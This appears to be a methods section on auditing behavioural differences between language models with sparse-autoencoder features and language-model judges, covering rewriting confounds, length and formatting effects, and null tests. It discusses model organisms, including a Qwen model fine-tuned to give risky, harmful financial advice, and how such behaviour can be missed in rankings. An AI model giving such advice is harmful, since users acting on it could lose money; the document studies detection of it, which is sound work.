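A language model that rewrites text replaces one style with another. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 properties of the writing. All three models moved each property in the same direction. When asked to improve the stories, they used more varied vocabulary and 67% more commas, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to "rewrite" had nearly the same effect, and asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by only 32%. Chatbot responses may already have some of this style, so they might change less than these stories, which people wrote.

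Some of these changes would affect features that a researcher might associate with a disposition. Words such as "because" and "therefore" became less common, and abstract nouns became more common. If Model A explains its reasoning more explicitly than Model B, rewriting both models' responses could make the models look more alike than they are.

Editing can even reverse what a writer meant. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a student essay which argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The model had also received an expert's comments on the essay, which may have encouraged it to change more than the grammar. Still, an edit like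 this could easily remove a feature such as hedging, and a judge would then assess a claim that the original response never made.

Using the same rewriter for both models helps, but it may change one model's responses more than the other's, because its effects depend on the original text. In van Nuenen's study, contractions such as "don't" fell sharply in transcribed speech but hardly at all in recollections that were already formal. A chatty model would therefore lose more of its style than a formal one. That is useful if chattiness is the suspected confound, but the rewriter may change other properties unequally too.

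Rewriting only one of the responses is riskier. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied judges that compare their own answers with another model's. Contrary to their expectation, a judge recognised its own answer more easily after paraphrasing the competing one into its own style, apparently because it then relied on which answer it agreed with. Neither of the compared models should therefore rewrite or judge the responses.

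### Rewriting twice to cancel the rewriter's changes

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much one property of a response, such as its length or sentiment, affects a reward model's score. Asking a language model to change only that property doesn't work well, because it also corrects typos and tidies the text. To cancel these unwanted changes, RATE has the response rewritten a second time, with the property changed back to its original state, and compares the two rewrites.

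For a response *y* without the property, let $y_1$ be a rewrite that has the property and $y_0$ a rewrite of $y_1$ that lacks it again. If the score is a sum of the property's contribution *a* and the contribution *e* of everything else the rewriter may change, then

$$R(y_1)-R(y) = (a_1-a_0) + (e_1-e_y)$$

$$R(y_1)-R(y_0) = (a_1-a_0) + (e_1-e_0)$$

The first comparison includes the difference between rewritten and original text. In the second, both texts have been through the rewriter, so $e_1$ and $e_0$ should be equal on average and cancel.

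Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel shouldn't affect the score. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite began with a vowel again but kept the corrected spelling, and it also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Over the full set of reviews, comparing the two rewrites gave an effect near zero however many typos the researchers added, while comparing the original with one rewrite gave an increasingly biased estimate as typos were added.

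The method can't directly compare two chatbots, because a rewriter can't change which model the ideas in a response came from. It can measure how much a surface property contributes to a feature difference, if the researcher measures feature activation instead of the reward score. In the household-repairs example, the feature for warnings was active in 60% of Model A's responses and 35% of Model B's. Suppose 80% of Model A's responses have a bold heading and none of Model B's do. The researcher has a third model remove the headings from Model A's responses and then put them back. If the feature is active 30 percentage points more often in the versions with the headings restored than in the versions without them, the headings account for 0.8 × 30, or 24, of the 25 points between the models.

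The rewriter's other changes cancel only if they are, on average, the same in both directions. This may not hold for formatting. If removing markdown also removes content, as it seems to have done in RM-Bench, a plain response that gains formatting and loses it again may have less content than the formatted version. Starting from formatted responses is safer because both texts lack whatever the first rewrite dropped, unless the rewriter adds new material when it restores the formatting.

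The other assumption is that contributions add up, which doesn't quite hold for a yes-or-no count. If a real warning has already activated a feature, a heading can't activate it again. The heading's effect is therefore smaller in responses that contain warnings, and an estimate from one set of prompts may not apply to another. Comparing the strength of the activation as well as its presence would show some of the effect that the count misses.

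The cost is modest. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

### Which edit suits which confound

| Suspected confound | Suitable edit | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Longer responses give features more chances to activate | Compare equal numbers of tokens from the beginning and from the end | Whether the behaviour usually occurs in the middle |
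| One model writes at greater length by default | Ask both models for the same length | Actual lengths, and the difference without the instruction |
| Markdown symbols | Delete them with search patterns | Features for fragments and short noun phrases |
| Lists and tables | Have a third model turn them into paragraphs | Word counts, and whether each warning or caveat remains |
| Stock phrases and habitual wording | Paraphrase both sides with the same third model | Whether a second rewriter gives the same result |
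| Different scripts for one language | Convert one script into the other | Names and foreign words |
| Different languages | Translate, and put both sides through the same model | Whether hedges and degrees of politeness survive |
| A heading or other property that may activate the feature by itself | Rewrite twice | Whether the rewriter makes the same other changes in both directions |

None of these edits replaces the separate counts of refusals, loops and empty responses. A rewriter may refuse to rewrite a harmful answer, which would remove the responses where a difference matters most.

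When a comparison needs several edits, translation or paraphrasing should come first, because the rewriter may add markdown. Removing markdown should come next. Truncation should come last, because both earlier steps change the number of tokens.

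## From a feature difference to a reported disposition, and how to test it

However a researcher adjusts the responses or their weights, a language model still has to describe the remaining feature differences in sentences. Any surface difference among them can end up described as a trait during labelling, merging or judging.

### From a heading to a trait

Suppose Model A's responses still contain the bold "Important note" heading from the household-repairs example. The first step is to relabel the feature that activates on it. Jiang and colleagues ask a language model for the most specific property that the ten active documents share and the ten inactive ones lack, preferably one property rather than a list. They also tell it to consider the text before the marked tokens. This helps when a feature responds to an idea that takes several words to express, but with a heading it encourages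 overinterpretation, because the ten active documents probably share more than the heading. If they are all practical guides, "gives careful practical guidance" fits them as well as "contains an 'Important note' heading" does.

The choice of examples can make this worse. In a case study of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Jiang and colleagues looked for features that became more frequent with each release. They based each new label on twenty GPT-5 responses in which the feature was active and twenty GPT-3.5 Turbo responses in which it was not. The two groups therefore also differ in other ways that the models' responses differ, such as length or layout, and the label may describe one of those differences instead of the feature.

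Two of the four resulting hypotheses are about form (hyphenated compounds and list-like layouts). Another is that newer models give more in-depth, nuanced explanations that acknowledge trade-offs. This may be true, but longer answers have more room for trade-offs, and Jiang and colleagues describe no control for length. If both groups of examples came from GPT-5, the labels would at least not reflect differences between the models.

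The language model that merges the features into hypotheses receives each feature's frequency difference and must give each hypothesis the largest difference among its features. If it combines the heading (25 points) with a feature for real warnings (3 points), the hypothesis that Model A is more cautious gets 25 points. The judge's count later replaces this figure, but only after the language model has used the differences to choose which hypotheses to write.

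Jiang and colleagues' judge receives the hypothesis and the response without the user's prompt. It can detect that Grok-4 asked for more context, but not whether the question was ambiguous. Its instructions also tell it to consider implicit signs of a property, so a heading could count as a sign of caution. It checks the same responses that produced the hypotheses, so it can't filter out differences that arose in them by chance.

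Jiang and colleagues tested how well new labels describe their features. For each of 100 features, they had a judge decide which documents fit the label, then compared its decisions with the feature's activations. On GPT-5's responses, labels for the Llama 70B SAE fit better than labels for a smaller model's SAE. On biology abstracts and a general collection of text, the two sets of labels fit about equally well. However, a label can agree with a feature's activations and still be wrong about their cause. If the heading "Important note" appears mostly in careful guides, the label "careful guidance" will predict the activations quite well even if the feature responds to the heading.

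Kempf and colleagues use a stronger judge. It reads the prompt and both responses, in random order, and they don't tell it which model the hypothesis favours. They instruct it to prefer consistent evidence from the whole response to small artefacts. This should reduce the influence of a single stray phrase, but it protects less against length and layout, which affect the whole response. The judge must also apply four tie-breakers before it may answer that neither response fits better, so it picks one response in some close cases that it would otherwise call ties.

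### The head-to-head test

Kempf and colleagues' comparison of the SAE method with the method based on a language model shows how a real disposition fares beside a large difference in length. They generated hypotheses from 1,000 WildChat prompts and tested them on 500 others. If the judge picks the predicted model in $n_+$ of *n* pairs and the other model in $n_-$, then

$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

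Frequency is the share of pairs to which the hypothesis applies, and accuracy is how often it identifies the right model in those pairs. The three language models that rated abstraction (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4) used the same scale to rate interestingness, which is how much the difference would matter to a practitioner if it were real.

The two methods had similar accuracy, frequency and interestingness overall. The language-model method's hypotheses were more abstract, averaging 3.8 to 4.3 in the three comparisons, against 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. Both methods averaged over 87% accuracy on the two fine-tuned models. On the two Gemini versions, the language-model method was 63.4% accurate and the SAE method was 72.3% accurate.

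One of the fine-tuned models was the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, whose responses are about a seventh as long as the original's. It is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers have given a known behaviour to test whether a method finds it. The table lists six hypotheses about it, shortened. The net difference is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the predicted model minus the share in which it picks the other, which equals frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1).

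| The fine-tuned model... | Method | Frequency | Accuracy | Net difference (points) | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is shorter and more concise | Language model | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| states false or unsupported information | Language model | 39.1% | 71.3% | 16.7 | 3.33 | 5.0 |
| gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often as a simplified or overconfident solution | SAE | 17.2% | 96.5% | 16.0 | 4.33 | 5.0 |
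| uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harm | SAE | 9.0% | 91.1% | 7.4 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4 | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| uses more pronouns that refer back, and promotes aggressive growth | SAE | 3.4% | 82.4% | 2.2 | 3.67 | 4.0 |

A ranking by net difference puts brevity first, at 0.73, and the plainest description of the harmful advice far below it, at 0.034. A reader who looked only at the top of the list would learn that the model is terse and miss the harmful advice, even though the evidence for it is strong. The harmful-advice hypothesis applied to 17 pairs and was right in all of them, which would happen by chance about once in 65,000 times in a two-sided test. It probably applied to so few pairs because few ordinary chat prompts ask for advice that could do damage. The same model could be dangerous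 for someone who uses it only for financial questions.

The other measures help only partly. Interestingness puts brevity at the bottom because raters are told to penalise purely stylistic findings. But they also have to assume each hypothesis is true, so they can't penalise one that misdescribes a surface difference as a trait. They gave the odd hypothesis about connecting words the same interestingness score, 4.33, as the clearest SAE hypothesis about harmful advice. Abstraction doesn't separate form from character at all, because its score depends on how much text someone would need to read to check the hypothesis. Brevity scores 4.0 because it is a property of the whole response.

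The two descriptions of harmful advice also differ fivefold in frequency, at 17 and 86 pairs. The SAE hypothesis covers more behaviour, because it includes advice that is merely counter-intuitive or against common practice. It also refers to simplified or overconfident solutions. An answer of 68 tokens has little room for qualifications, so the judge may have counted some harmless short answers as simplified. If so, the difference in length contributed to a finding about harm.

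### What both methods reported when the target was missing

In the second model organism, a version of gemma-2-9b-it that assumes the user is female, both methods missed the target behaviour. The language-model method's hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gives shorter, less detailed answers had 97.3% accuracy at 83.0% frequency. The SAE method's hypothesis that the original model gives more structured explanations had 97.9% accuracy at 86.8% frequency. Both hypotheses describe side effects of the fine-tuning, though their figures are higher than almost any in the Qwen comparison.

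Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model assumed a female user when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to reveal an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. Kempf and colleagues collected 200 responses per model to each of these prompts. Both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, and the original model did so slightly more often than the fine-tuned one. A test with 513 prompts, all rated 5, also found no significant difference.

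They conclude that the behaviour hardly appeared in the outputs, so no method that reads only outputs could have found it. They suggest that prompts chosen to elicit the behaviour might still reveal it. The result on the 513 prompts suggests this would be hard, because a language model had already selected those prompts for their suitability. Useful prompts would probably have to resemble the wedding question more closely. A researcher with access to the models' predicted probabilities could also try *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens, even on text unrelated to the trained behaviour.

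The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also inconsistent in classifying this behaviour. Two responses about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but it classified one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. Such inconsistency adds noise that could hide a small difference, but it can't explain why both methods produced such accurate hypotheses about length. Even when a disposition doesn't show up in the responses, the search returns a full list of other differences.

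### Missing features

A disposition can also be visible in the responses but have no feature of its own in the SAE. This is a practical concern for safety because harmful features were removed from Goodfire's SAE. In one test, Jiang and colleagues planted a few texts with unusual combinations of properties, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in a larger collection. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 features recovered none of the combinations. Missing features seem to be the reason, since none of the SAE's labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

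A disposition without its own feature may show up through its wording, but this is an inference that neither Jiang and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues test. Deleting a feature from a finished SAE doesn't change how the others activate, so the disposition can't move into them. But if the feature for recklessness were deleted, features for accompanying words would remain, such as one for "or" in a sentence that recommends something reckless. The hypotheses about connecting words and pronouns look like examples of this.

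However, the mixture of wording and conduct has a simpler explanation. SAE features often respond to particular words in particular contexts, even in a complete dictionary, and Kempf and colleagues attribute the mixture to this. The SAE method also found the harmful advice fairly directly, so its dictionary can't have lost everything relevant. A researcher could test the inference by deleting the harmful features from the ranked list of an SAE that still has them, then checking whether the hypotheses about the Qwen pair shift from harm to wording.

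Access to the models' internals doesn't remove these uncertainties. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that finding a feature for confessing past faults only in a fine-tuned model doesn't show that the feature affects what the model does. The original model may also have the capacity even if the feature wasn't found there. Methods that learn features for both models together can also misclassify a feature as new when fine-tuning has only rotated it. A reader model gives even weaker evidence about mechanisms, because its features are its own and not those of the models being compared.

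### Five tests of a reported disposition

| Test | Expected result if all is well | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two samples from one model | Hypotheses are right about half the time on new prompts | The method is turning noise into findings |
| Compare one model with and without an instruction about length or markdown | Features for form change, and the feature behind the disposition does not | The feature responds to form, or the instruction changed the model's conduct |
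| Plant a disposition and keep length equal | The planted disposition leads the list | The method misses dispositions even without interference from length |
| Train a classifier on surface properties alone | It can hardly tell the models apart after the controls | Surface differences remain that could explain the finding |
| Relate the feature to length within one model | Little or no relation | Length could produce the gap between the models |

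A null test that compares two samples from one model should include the summary and the judge as well as the feature counts, because a language model asked for up to ten hypotheses will probably write some whatever input it receives. If a hypothesis applies to 100 held-out pairs, it will usually be right in 40 to 60 of them by chance. The test would also show how weak Jiang and colleagues' one-point threshold is. If the judge's verdicts on two samples differ for 200 of 1,000 prompts, a hypothesis has about a 22% chance of exceeding the threshold in the predicted direction, even on new prompts.

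Kaplan's null test used scores for a disposition. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used repeated runs in a similar way, but measured word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between responses from an API and a chat interface on a test of social bias. Without web search, overlap averaged 0.59 between API runs, 0.40 between chat runs, and 0.15 between an API run and a chat run. The interface clearly changed the responses more than chance variation between runs did. But API responses were generally shorter and sometimes contained only the chosen answer, so much of the change may have been in length.

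*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) includes a null test of a method that compares models' internal activations, and reports no spurious features when the models had no fine-tuning difference. Its comparison with other methods is less useful on this point, because it counts a method's failure to find any valid feature as a false positive rather than a miss. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues describe a null test, so testing the reader-model method this way remains a proposal.

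Jiang and colleagues tested one model with different instructions, using evaluation and deployment prompts, but those instructions weren't about form. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compared a model's ten most active features with and without an instruction to write one, two or three sentences, and identified two features that probably encode length or formatting. These features are inside the model that follows the instruction, so they don't show how a reader model would respond to the resulting text.

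For the reader-model method, this test is also a proposal, and the Qwen pair would be a good place to start. The researcher would ask the original model for answers of about 70 tokens and compare them with its usual ones. Neither set comes from a model trained to give risky advice, so if the judge finds the short answers "simplified or overly confident" more often, brevity probably accounts for part of the 17.2% frequency. The researcher would still need to read some answers, because a model told to be brief may really leave out its warnings, as Han's did.

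**A planted disposition at equal length.** Some of the tones Jiang and colleagues tested were dispositions. One system prompt told the model to consider risks and warn users in advance, and another told it to challenge the user's assumptions. Kempf and colleagues gave their model organisms dispositions by fine-tuning, which is more realistic than using a system prompt. But neither study kept response length equal, and both fine-tuned models wrote much shorter responses than the original models.

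A better proposed version would vary caution and length separately. One model would answer the same prompts in four ways, with and without an instruction to be cautious, and at its usual length or in about 100 words. Suppose that at the usual length a feature is active in 45% of cautious answers and 20% of ordinary ones, and that in short answers the figures are 30% and 8%. Caution then raises the rate by 25 points at the usual length and 22 points in short answers, so the feature responds to caution at both lengths. If the gap in short answers were only 2 points, the feature would be a poor basis for a claim about caution, unless reading those answers showed that they had lost the warnings.

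**A classifier using only surface features.** Researchers have run this test many times, mostly for other purposes. Sun and colleagues ran it on language models with markdown alone. On base models, which have had no chat training, accuracy was only 38.5%, about half the figure for the chat models. Formatting habits therefore seem to come largely from chat training, so two chat versions of the same base model may still differ greatly in form.

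Studies of how to detect AI-written text use similar classifiers to find shortcuts in their data. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses 27 properties of the text, such as word length, punctuation and line breaks, but not the words themselves. It tests all 27 together to see whether a shortcut exists, then each one separately to find the source. In two collections of abstracts, four formatting properties scored only 0.52 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, but a classifier that used word frequencies scored at least 0.99. The study attributes the high score to a difference in average word length. A near-chance score on formatting alone therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut.

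The choice of properties matters for the same reason as in reweighting. *SV-Detect* (2026) built a classifier from simple search patterns and scored 76 to 82 on one benchmark and 88 to 91 on another, where 50 is chance. Its patterns include dashes, headings, casual hedges, and phrases such as "in conclusion". Hedges would be a questionable choice for comparing dispositions because they may be part of the disposition.

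Removing a property from the classifier can also leave information about it in the remaining properties. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) dropped its two direct measures of length, and accuracy fell only from 91.74% to 90.98%. This small drop doesn't rule out an effect of length, because the remaining properties included lexical diversity, which usually falls as a text grows. The study therefore also refitted the classifier within four ranges of length, which is a better check. A simpler precaution is to measure diversity over a moving window of 50 tokens, as Zilinskas and colleagues do.

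**The feature and length within one model.** One test is whether a feature is more common in a model's longer responses than in its shorter ones. If it is, a difference in length between two models could also produce a gap in how common the feature is. Bhalla and colleagues ran a version of this test on pairs of human-rated responses, and Zhang and colleagues found features that track length in one model's reasoning. A relation within one model makes length a possible explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show that length is the cause.

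*Not the Same Protector* (2026) shows why both comparisons are necessary. It tests whether chatbots give certain protective directives through an API, in text chat and in voice chat, with 30 responses in each condition. For every model, voice responses that contained one of these directives were longer than those that didn't. But GPT's voice and text responses were about equally long (medians of 113 and 118 words), and the number containing a directive still fell from 30 in text to 21 in voice. Gemini's API and voice responses had medians of 45 and 44 words, and the number fell from 30 to 25. Chance would produce a split as uneven as GPT's about 0.2% of the time and one as uneven as Gemini's about 5% of the time, so length can't be the whole explanation, at least for GPT.

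### Printing the surface profile beside the finding

A table of surface properties beside the main result lets readers judge what else changed. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make Qwen3-8B more creative, provides a good example. Two of its methods, DGRPO and DARLING, train Qwen directly and reward varied, high-quality answers. In the third, creative priming, a second model writes a short hint for each prompt and Qwen stays unchanged. Each method produced 64 responses to each of 100 prompts. Deviation measures how far a response is in meaning from the closest of 64 ordinary Qwen responses, on a scale from 0 to 100.

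| | Ordinary Qwen | DGRPO | DARLING | Creative priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Tokens per response | 260.8 | 22.7 | 410.0 | 140.6 |
| Words per sentence | 12.9 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 20.9 |
| Responses with headings | 24.7% | 0.1% | 46.4% | 0.4% |
| Responses with bold type | 81.3% | 0.5% | 88.2% | 39.9% |
| Responses with lists | 43.0% | 0.5% | 86.0% | 8.1% |
| Difference in function words | – | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

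The three methods have almost the same deviation, so by that score alone they would seem to depart equally from ordinary Qwen. The other rows show how differently they write. DGRPO reduces most answers to a line, while DARLING writes longer answers and doubles the use of lists. The last row compares how often the responses use common words such as "the" and "of", which carry little information about the topic.

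Albalak and colleagues conclude that DARLING's deviation is largely a change of style, and that creative priming changes what the model says more than how it writes. The first conclusion fits the table well, but the second rests mainly on the last row, and the other rows partly contradict it. With creative priming, responses are about half as long as ordinary Qwen's, sentences are 62% longer, and lists nearly disappear. The content may have changed too, but we can't tell from this profile whether it changed more than the style.

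The last row also lacks a baseline. Ordinary Qwen's difference from itself is zero by definition, but two separate samples of its responses would differ slightly by chance. A profile comparing two chatbots could include a column for a second sample from one of them, along with rows for reply language, refusals, loops and empty responses. Readers could use the second sample to tell whether a value such as 0.045 reflects a small change of style or is close to the difference expected by chance.
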